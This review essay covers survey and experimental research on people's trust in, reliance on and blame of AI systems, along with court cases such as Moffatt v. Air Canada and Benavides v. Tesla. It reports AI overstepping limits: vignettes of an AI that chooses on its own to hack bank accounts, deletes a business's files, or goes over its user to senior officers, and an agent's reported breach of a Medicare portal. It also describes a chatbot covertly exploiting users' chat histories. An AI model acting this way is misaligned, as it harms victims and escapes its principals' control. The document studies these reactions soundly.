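DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found something different over the same period. TechTarget (2025) reports that the share of developers using AI in DORA's survey rose from 76% to 90%, while the share who trusted it "a little" or "not at all" fell from 39.2% to 30%. But it also reports that the share who trusted it at least somewhat fell from 87.9% to 70%. The two trust figures for 2024 add up to 127%, so they must count some people twice, and it is unclear whether trust rose or fell. Reliance was common, with 65% of respondents in Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) relying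 on AI at least a moderate amount, not far from the 70% who trusted it at least somewhat.

The newest survey looks at first like a dramatic recovery. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of developers have some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. But Stack Overflow had replaced the answers people could choose from, so the two figures measure different things. The new answers are more informative than the old ones:

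| How developers trust AI's output at work, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Many of the developers who said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy might have chosen one of the first three answers if those had been offered. Their trust depends on the task, a property Lee and See call specificity.

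### Convenience and low stakes

A tool can be worth using even if it is often wrong. Suppose a suggestion from a coding tool saves 20 minutes when it is right and wastes 10 when it is wrong. If the tool is right only 40% of the time, it still saves an average of two minutes per suggestion (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10). A developer could honestly report distrusting it and still use it every day. The calculation changes if the developer misses a mistake, since a bug that reaches customers can take days to fix.

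*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises software researchers, some of them at companies that sell these tools, for treating a high acceptance rate as a measure of trust. Time pressure, the task and possible consequences also affect what developers accept.

People seem to use AI most where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers who work with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. The pattern is similar among the general public. In the full results of Quinnipiac's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of Americans had used AI to research something they were curious about, but 20% had used it for medical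 advice and 15% for personal advice. People also have fewer medical questions than questions they are merely curious about, so caution may explain only part of the difference.

The 20% who had asked AI for medical advice could be mostly the same people as the 21% who trusted it at least most of the time. If so, hardly anyone who distrusted AI was asking it medical questions. Quinnipiac's published totals don't show how much the two groups overlap, but nothing in them suggests that people who distrust AI feel they have to use it when a lot is at stake.

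Convenience therefore explains most of the gap between trust and voluntary use. People who use AI because it is convenient would still be cautious about it, as developers are in their answers, whereas people with confidence in Luhmann's sense would not be thinking about the risk of each task.

### The alternatives people have

How convenient AI is depends on what else people could turn to. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for an hour or more each. The students compared pairs of answers to questions about electrical engineering, one from a human source and one from an AI system, and thought aloud as they chose. Some answers were deliberately wrong. The students first saw the answers without source labels, then with labels that were correct in one round and swapped in another.

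The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but said they avoided asking them for help because they were afraid of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They relied on AI because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student called AI "terrible at math" but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another liked being able to check things in private and admitted to using AI "way more than I probably should".

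The student working at 2 a.m. sees no alternative, as people do when they rely on something out of confidence, although the student could presumably have waited until morning. The student who uses AI too much knows that it is a choice and half regrets it, which is closer to trust in Luhmann's sense. The first student also worries about mistakes, so seeing no alternative does not guarantee confidence.

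Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance have different causes and may operate independently. Eight volunteers from one field are too few to establish that, and the study recorded what students said about their habits, not how often they used AI. The study does show that a student can have reasons for relying on AI that are unrelated to its accuracy, and making the AI more accurate would do little to send such a student back to a teaching assistant.

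Something similar may happen on a larger scale where people distrust each other. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) combines Gillespie and colleagues' figures on trust in AI with World Values Survey data on trust in other people. Across 38 countries, trust in AI tended to be higher where trust in people was lower, with a correlation of −0.35. The study proposes a "substitution hypothesis" that AI can make up for people and institutions that seem untrustworthy. For example, someone who expects a local official to want a bribe might prefer software to handle the application.

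The correlation is modest, accounting for about 12% of the variation between countries. With only 38 countries, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.60 to −0.03. Wealth is an obvious alternative explanation, because people in advanced economies trust AI less and, in many of those countries, trust each other more. A pattern between countries also need not hold between individuals. Everett and colleagues reported that people in England who trusted others more also tended to trust automated technology more.

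If the substitution hypothesis is right, it counts against treating AI like money, because people who turn to AI out of distrust of officials are comparing alternatives, even if they dislike all of them.

### Chosen, required and imposed use

The polls mix people who choose to use AI with people whose employers expect it. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the software company Adaptavist. In the survey, 52% said their organisation's expectations led them to use AI more than necessary, 58% said AI use was becoming a formal measure of performance, and 37% worried that they could lose their jobs if they didn't use it. Adaptavist has a commercial interest in how companies adopt software, but pressure from employers could explain the rise in developers' use of AI at least as well as convenience does.

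Convenience cannot explain why people would use a tool more than their work requires. Confidence in Luhmann's sense does not describe this well either, because a developer who fears dismissal has considered the alternative and found it worse. Such a developer is complying with an order. A developer who distrusts the tool will probably keep using it and complain, as Luhmann expects people to do after confidence fails, but the threat of dismissal is enough to explain this response.

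It is often unclear whether people choose to use AI or have to. Half of the employees whom Gillespie and colleagues surveyed felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI, and more than three-quarters of students had felt unable to complete their work without it. They may not have been ordered to use it. But as more colleagues or classmates take up AI, refusing it becomes a greater disadvantage, and people can end up needing it to keep up.

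In *Survey Questions*, DORA asked developers how much they trusted the quality of AI's output, how much they relied on AI, and how far they felt that using it at work was mandatory. If choice matters as Luhmann thought, the answers should show that developers who feel free to refuse AI rely on it much less when they distrust it, while those who feel obliged to use it rely on it about equally whether they trust it or not.

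People subject to AI decisions can depend on AI without using it or, strictly speaking, relying on it, as when a company rejects a job applicant on the advice of screening software. Questions about how often people use AI miss such applicants, as well as many people who don't know that AI is involved. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that about half of respondents did not feel they understood AI or when and how it is used.

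Most people say they would refuse some kinds of imposed AI if they could. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of Americans were unwilling to take a job in which an AI program supervised them directly and assigned their tasks and schedules. If an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81% would want both the tool and a human to read their scans, and only 3% would want the AI alone.

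The poll questions were hypothetical, and people who need work may accept what they said they would refuse. Many delivery riders already take their orders from an app. A study that followed riders after the app had treated them unfairly could show whether they moved to another company or stayed and complained, and whether that depended on having another company to move to.

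## Whom people blame when an AI system fails

A delivery rider who loses a day's pay because of a fault in an app can be angry with the app, the company that runs it, or himself for taking the job. Each view of what relying on AI resembles implies a different target for his anger, so whom people blame is a useful test of these views. People who say they trust an app may mean the software or the company, but after a failure they usually say whose fault it was.

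### What each view predicts

If people trust AI much as they trust each other, they are likely to resent the AI itself when it lets them down, as parents resent a babysitter who leaves the child alone. If relying on AI is like relying on money or aviation, they are likely to blame whoever runs or regulates the system, since people rarely get angry at money itself. Philosophers who think people can rely on AI but cannot trust it would expect people, on reflection, to resent developers and operators. If AI combines a personal manner with an impersonal system, people may first resent the chatbot that misled them, then turn to the company for a refund.

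Under Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence, people whose trust in an AI system fails also have a reason to blame themselves, because trust in his sense involves a choice. Baier, Holton and other philosophers instead associate failed trust with a sense of betrayal, which doesn't require a choice. For example, parents can betray their children, who did not choose them.

People can blame an AI system and also regret relying on it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her tax return instead of paying her accountant, and it wrongly assures her that she can deduct her rent. When the tax office fines her, she may feel that the chatbot misled her and also that she should have paid the accountant. Being angrier with the chatbot need not make her regret her decision any less. But if a researcher asks her to divide 100 points of blame between herself and the chatbot, giving more points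 to one means giving fewer to the other.

Most experiments study onlookers, who read about a crash or a bad loan and say who was at fault. Because onlookers cannot feel the user's regret, there is much more evidence about how people blame others for relying on AI than about how they blame themselves.

### Human drivers and automated cars

Much of the early evidence concerns cars. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020) described crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver steered while the other watched and could take over, and each could be a human or a machine.

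When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first experiment, with 786 people, a machine at fault scored about 82 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility combined, and a human at fault about 86. But when both drivers made mistakes, with the main driver failing to swerve and the second failing to step in, humans scored about 17 points higher than machines for the same mistake. In a second experiment, the difference was at least 13 points.

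People seemed to blame a machine less when it shared the driving with a human. A machine that was the main driver received a blame score of 68 when its backup was another machine, but 57 when its backup was a person. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so the lower score was not due to a belief that the machine was a worse driver. In a third experiment, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, humans and machines received about the same blame.

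Where Awad and colleagues asked about both the car and its manufacturer, they combined the two ratings, so we cannot tell from their figures whether people blamed the machine or the company. Participants also gave some blame to the occupants of fully automated cars, who had no control over the driving. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may seem to accept some responsibility simply by getting in. This is close to Luhmann's view, except that onlookers held the decision to get in against the occupants, who might not have regretted it themselves.

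*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same mistakes. In the first study, each of 198 participants read about six crashes, all caused either by human drivers or by automated cars. A second study of 317 people had the same overall result, but was inconclusive for simple driving situations. Each car had only one driver, so participants could not assign any of the blame to a co-driver.

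The participants blamed the machines more, but not because they expected better driving from them. If anything, they thought a machine more likely to make a mistake. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard without expecting them to meet it.

In the same study, people who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more for crashing, though trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame. These people may have felt betrayed, since someone who never trusted the car has less reason to feel let down. But if betrayal were the explanation, trust in other drivers would probably also predict blame among participants who judged human drivers, and it did not.

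### The nearest human

When humans and machines share control, a person may be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the system.

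One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Two weeks after the accident, a newspaper ran a headline blaming it "primarily" on human error.

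Elish chose accidents that illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. The operators did make mistakes, but she argues that they received more blame than their control over the plant warranted. Her argument is reasonable, but there is no agreed way to measure how much blame they deserved.

Companies often expect drivers to supervise a car's automation. People blame these drivers even for crashes they had little chance of preventing, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022). Drivers who supervise for long periods lose track of what the car is doing and may not have enough time to catch up if the automation suddenly fails.

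In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but was looking at a phone. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez faced criminal punishment. Because Vasquez had been careless, the case fits Elish's description only in part.

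People who imagine themselves in the operator's place also accept more responsibility when their partner is an AI system. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 people in all. Participants read that a bank had found a two-member team responsible for a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team consisted of a human and either an AI system or a human colleague. Participants were not told which member had caused the mistake, and used a slider to divide responsibility between the two.

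| Study | People | Whose responsibility | Score beside an AI | Score beside a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Participant's own | 48 | 41 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Another employee's | About 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | | Another employee's | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | 296 | Participant's own | 59 | 48 |
| 4, own role | 601 in both versions | Participant's own | 56 | 45 |
| 4, onlooker | | Another employee's | 64 | 55 |

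A score of 50 means an even split. In the third and fourth studies, people who imagined a human colleague gave themselves slightly less than half the responsibility, while those who imagined an AI system gave themselves slightly more than half. In the first study, even people with an AI teammate gave themselves slightly less than half. So the AI mostly made people less inclined to shift responsibility onto their partner, but did not make them take all the responsibility themselves.

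Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to autonomy. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose than a human colleague, and in the second study this belief accounted statistically for 5 of the 12 points of difference. Participants' beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the difference in the fourth study. Lewandowsky and colleagues had suggested something similar about people who ran the simulated pasteurisation plant.

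This self-blame differs somewhat from the regret Luhmann describes, because in the story the bank had assigned the AI to the team, so participants could hardly regret choosing it. They also had no way to attribute responsibility to the bank or the AI's supplier. To test Luhmann's idea, a study could let half the participants choose the AI as a teammate and assign it to the rest. If choice matters as he thought, those who chose it should blame themselves more for the same mistake.

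### Causing harm and deserving blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked about causation and blame separately, because something can cause harm without deserving blame, as when a loose roof tile injures someone. They also varied the AI's autonomy, which Nyilasy and colleagues had only measured.

Participants read that an AI system had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. In one version, he ordered it to break into the accounts. In another, he asked it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI itself decided to hack them. In a third, the AI also chose the goal, because it had come to value influence over society. Participants rated how much they blamed each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one did not require them to excuse another. A later study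 added the AI's developer. The first study had 50 participants and the others had about 160 each.

| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | Not mentioned |
| User orders the hacking, developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
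| User asks for money, AI decides to hack, developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

People blamed the AI much more when it decided on the crime than when it obeyed an order. They made little distinction between an AI that chose only the means and one that also chose the goal. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes a similar result from an experiment with robots, in which participants blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and an autonomous one almost as much as a human. In another experiment the paper cites, people instead gave more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency.

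Participants' ratings of causation and blame differed most clearly when the AI followed an order. They scored the obedient AI at 62 for causing the loss but only 47 for blame. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI ordered Brown to hack the bank and he obeyed, Brown scored 84 for causing the loss and 87 for blame. So people partly excused an AI for following orders but did not excuse a person, presumably because they thought Brown could have refused.

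When the AI chose the crime itself, it scored 74 for blame, not far below its score of 80 for causing the loss. A human who made the same choice scored 94 for blame. This is fairly good evidence that people can blame an AI system itself, not merely as a stand-in for its developer. Mentioning a negligent developer in the story did not significantly lower the AI's blame score.

The user's score did fall, from 50 to 36, even though the new version added that Brown had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. It fell further, to 28, when Carro and Lagnado left out the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. People seem to blame the user less when the story includes more parties to blame. This is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone, but Brown had asked for something innocent and was not employed to watch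 the AI.

### Blame without betrayal

People can blame something without feeling wronged by it, as when they blame the weather for a poor harvest. A high blame score therefore doesn't necessarily indicate resentment. Asking people what they think an AI system did helps show whether they feel wronged by it.

Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them invented conversations in which a chatbot broke a moral rule. In the betrayal scenario, the chatbot answered a question well and then revealed that it was using the person's entire chat history to improve its own performance and profits. Six participants thought this was bad behaviour, six thought it was good, and 15 had mixed feelings. They talked about consent and privacy, but none described the behaviour as disloyal. Five suggested that the user should have known better.

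Many interviewees also blamed people. Earlier in the interviews, 17 had raised the problem of how humans use AI, and one said that "the worst parts of ChatGPT are the humans behind it". These remarks fit the view that trust in AI resembles trust in money or aviation better than the view that it resembles trust between people.

Other scenarios drew stronger reactions to the AI itself. In one, a chatbot in a military setting bypassed the person it worked for and sent its analysis to senior officers. Twenty of the 28 called this bad behaviour, citing insubordination and acting without permission. One described it as "pretty much rebellion". They seemed to expect obedience from the AI, which people can expect from a subordinate without expecting loyalty in return for their trust.

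The interviews are weak evidence that people never feel betrayed by AI. Companies commonly use chat histories to improve their products, and many people probably know this. The participants were also commenting on a screenshot of a stranger's conversation. A companion chatbot that repeated a user's secret to the user's partner would be a harder test, especially if Banks had interviewed that user. People react strongly even to an airbag that might kill them, so it would be surprising if nobody felt betrayed by such a chatbot.

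### When the AI cannot bear the fault

An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it cannot pay compensation. In a court case, people who blame the AI therefore have to put its share of the fault somewhere else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested what happens to that share.

In one study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in two cases each. The harms included a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's files. The participants first learned the legal tests for fault, which concern whether a party took reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without that party, and whether the party could have foreseen it. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention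 checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One participant blamed the AI most for deleting files "without checking with anyone first".

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame" and "legally relevant fault" interchangeably, but a participant who gives an AI system 15% of the fault under a test of reasonable care may not blame it in the sense of resenting it. Participants who thought of everyday AI systems as more like a mind were barely more likely to find the AI at fault, and the correlations of 0.12 and 0.11 could easily be due to chance.

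The participants then learned that the AI could not bear any fault, and they divided the fault again. One participant had first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. In the second division, this participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the company's to 30%. If the company had taken over the AI's share, it would have had 55%. If everyone's share had grown in proportion, the victim would have had about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%.

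The victim's share of the fault affects compensation. Under a rule that reduces compensation by that share, a victim with a $100,000 injury receives $90,000 if 10% at fault and $75,000 if 25% at fault. Some American states still use a stricter rule, under which a victim with any fault receives nothing.

In 71 of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault (73%), some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. But many of these participants had only increased everyone's share in proportion. The victim or the user received more than a proportional increase in 26 of 95 judgements (27%), which is better evidence that people redirected the blame. The 73% figure is still relevant to anyone who thinks a company should answer for everything its AI does, as employers generally do for their staff. One participant who took that position wrote that the AI's "creator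 should bear the burden".

### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Who could receive blame | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Human and machine drivers, with the maker's rating included in the machine's | Shared control of a car | People blamed the machine less when both drivers erred |
| Franklin and colleagues | One driver, human or machine | Drove alone | People blamed the machine more |
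| Nyilasy and colleagues | The two members of a team, on one slider | Helped with loans | People held a human more responsible beside an AI than beside a colleague |
| Carro and Lagnado | User, AI and sometimes developer, on separate scales | Obeyed, or decided by itself | People blamed the user for orders and the AI for its own decisions |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Victim, company, user and AI, sharing 100% | Took part in accidental harm | About a third gave the AI some legal fault |

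The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues compared an automated car in one story with a human driver in another, whereas Awad and colleagues also put the two in the same car. A person could consistently blame an automated car more than a human driver for running a red light, and also blame the human who was supposed to be watching more than the car. The first judgement is about the standard a driver should meet, and the second is about which party should have prevented the crash.

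The AI's autonomy explains much of the rest. An AI that helps a bank employee with loans seems to work within limits that other people set, while the AI that decided to rob a bank had gone beyond anything its user asked for. As companies give AI agents more freedom to act, public reactions may come to resemble the bank robbery results more than the loan results, though such a serious crime probably draws more blame than an ordinary mistake.

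Whom people blame also depends on whether a company is among the options. Participants who could choose only between a human and an AI could not blame the developer, and some of the responsibility that bank employees took on may belong to the bank. When Carro and Lagnado included a negligent developer, participants blamed it more than the AI in both versions of the story. The comparison with money and aviation predicts this, but participants also still blamed the AI, which the comparison does not predict.

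### Court rulings and political reactions

Legal liability determines who has to pay or face punishment, and it can differ from moral blame. An employer who did nothing wrong may have to compensate the victim of an employee's mistake. Nguyen and colleagues note that European Union rules will make companies liable for harm from defective AI products released on or after 9 December 2026, even if nobody proves negligence. A ruling against a company therefore does not show that people resent the company or have forgiven the AI.

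In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

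Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website, in effect blaming the customer for relying on the chatbot. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than another. He may still have been angry with the chatbot or regretted not checking, but the tribunal did not address either in its ruling because it only had to decide whether the airline had to pay.

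Companies have differed in how much responsibility they accept. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019) contrasts two companies' responses to crashes in 2016. Google accepted partial responsibility after one of its self-driving cars hit a bus. But after a fatal crash in a car using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, Tesla stressed that drivers must assume "control and responsibility".

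A jury in Miami weighed that argument in *Benavides v. Tesla*. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

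In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce Tesla's total from about $243 million to about $172 million.

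The division of fault resembles what Awad and colleagues found, since the human received the larger share when both he and the car had failed. The punitive damages suggest that the jurors also condemned Tesla's conduct. But McGee had settled with the families before the trial, so the jury could not order him to pay punitive damages. The size of the award therefore does not show that the jurors thought worse of Tesla than of him. They also could not assign any fault to Autopilot itself.

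The reaction to an incident in Australia shows whom people can blame when those affected did not choose to rely on the AI. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began to plan tighter rules. Carro and Lagnado's participants might have put much of the blame on an agent that acted on its own, but a government can regulate only the people and companies behind it.

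Politicians' statements don't reliably show how angry the public was, or with whom. But patients whose records are in Medicare's systems had made no decision about OpenAI's agent, so they had none to regret. In Luhmann's terms, the breach was a danger to them and a risk for OpenAI.

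## How reliance falls and recovers after errors

Someone who blames a chatbot for a mistake may still use it the next day. How quickly people return to an AI system after it fails, and what brings them back, help show why they rely on it. If they judge it by its performance, their reliance should fall after errors and recover after a run of good results, and an apology should matter only if it gives them information about future performance. If they judge it by what they take to be its motives, a sincere apology should help, but one sign of bad faith should do lasting harm to their trust, even if the system performs well afterward.

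### Lee and Moray's model

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published the classic study of how trust in a machine changes over time. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust from 1 to 10 after each one, and that pump faults began on trials 26 and 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that one fault lasted a single trial and the other affected every trial on another day. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault began.

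Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give its coefficients:

*T*(*t*) = 0.570 *T*(*t*−1) − 0.740 *F*(*t*) + 0.296 *F*(*t*−1) + 0.062 *P*(*t*) − 0.013 *P*(*t*−1) + *a*(*t*)

- *T*(*t*) is the trust rating after trial *t*, and *T*(*t*−1) is the rating after the trial before. The coefficient 0.570 means that 57% of the earlier rating carries over.
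- *F*(*t*) is the size of the fault on a scale of codes, from 0 for no fault to 4 for a pump that is 35% off its setting.
- *P*(*t*) is the plant's performance, as a percentage of the best possible.
- *F*(*t*−1) and *P*(*t*−1) are the fault and the performance on the previous trial. Their signs are reversed because the earlier trust rating already reflects them, and these terms cancel part of what it carries over.
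- *a*(*t*) is random variation that the equation does not explain.

If the plant has been running without faults at 80% of its best performance, the equation gives a trust level of about 9.1. If the largest fault then occurs for one trial and cuts performance to 60%, trust drops to 4.9, then rises to 8.2, 8.6 and 8.8 over the next three normal trials. If the fault continues, trust falls to about 2.7.

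The equation includes nothing older than the previous trial. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding older trials did not improve the fit. An old failure therefore affects trust only through the most recent trial, and good performance gradually erases its effect. People who felt betrayed would presumably take longer to recover, but a pump has no motives to judge, and nobody in the experiment gave participants reason to suspect bad faith. The study shows that trust can follow performance closely when people have little else to base it on.

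The equation also predicts that if the plant performed perfectly, trust would settle at 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) criticises this type of model for such out-of-range predictions and for missing the way trust stabilises with experience. However, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) finds that a similarly simple model, in which trust moves gradually towards a level that depends on performance, is still a reasonable approximation.

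Reliance depends on more than trust. In later experiments with the plant, Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators' use of the automatic controllers depended on both their trust and their confidence in their own ability to run the plant by hand. A model with these two factors and individual biases explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in use. An operator who has lost trust in an automatic pump may therefore leave it on if he thinks he would do worse himself.

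### Why errors count for more than successes

To study how single errors affect trust, Yang and colleagues asked 75 people to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. An automated aid, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, advised them. The aid's failures changed their trust ratings more than its successes did.

People who cared only about performance would also lower their reliance more after an error than they would raise it after a correct answer, so this pattern need not reflect resentment. Errors by a reliable system are rare, so people learn more from each one than from each correct answer. If an aid has been right nine times out of ten, one more correct answer raises its record from 90% to 91%, while one more error lowers it to 82%.

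Other results are harder to explain if trust simply tracks the aid's performance. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a failure by the aid reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, even though the participant chose that answer. In *Trust in automation part II*, a 1996 study of a simulated plant, Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it did not affect the plant's output. This reaction may have been sensible, since a fault that does no harm at first can cause harm later.

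### Whether people forgive machines less than people

Older research suggests that people judge machines' errors more harshly than human ones. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that students at first considered an automated aid trustworthy, but came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing them make mistakes. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this distrust, but sometimes led students to trust an aid that did not deserve it. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, argued that people judge machines more harshly because they expect them to be nearly perfect, so errors stand out, whereas they expect other people to make occasional mistakes.

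*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on how errors affect reliance. In the first, 361 people were asked to forecast how well 10 business students had done, using information from the students' applications. Beforehand, some saw how a statistical model did on 15 other students, some made practice forecasts for 15 students and received feedback on them, some did both, and some did neither. Then, before making their forecasts for the 10 students, all of them chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

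People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, and in most of the studies this was true even of those who had seen it beat the human forecaster. In the first study, the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. People who had not seen the model's results rated their confidence in its forecasts at 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5, compared with 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Feedback on participants' own, larger errors had no clear effect on their confidence in themselves.

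In this study, "seeing an algorithm err" meant seeing more than one mistake. The business students' success was hard to predict, and the model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average. Participants had also heard that "thoughtful analysts" built the model, so they may have expected much more accurate forecasts. This supports the explanation based on expectations, but the results might differ for a system that is nearly always right.

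Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This can be reconciled with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also rated the model above themselves before they saw it perform. People can prefer an algorithm at first and drop it after seeing its mistakes.

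If people are harsh on machines because they expect perfection, a more humanlike machine should keep their trust longer. De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Almost Human*, using three experiments in which a computer, an animated character or a human gave advice that gradually became less reliable. They found that trust in the more humanlike agents fell less, especially when participants were more uncertain. When the agents tried to repair trust as a person would, the differences between them largely disappeared.

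The result may not be robust. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) repeated the experiment in a new setting. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The accuracy of the advice fell in stages from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

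### Errors by language models

These experiments used simple aids that gave a number or picked an option. A chatbot can also argue for its answer, and it may sound just as persuasive when it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for, so that it was always right, always wrong or right half the time.

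When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, models that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and models that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the models' records made no reliable difference, with rates of 38% for those that had always been right and 48% for those that had always been wrong. Reliance started high and fell only when people had evidence of errors.

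This supports the view that reliance follows performance only when people can see it. Participants in the simulated plant could watch a pump fail. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects may never find out that the answer was wrong, in which case the error would not reduce their reliance.

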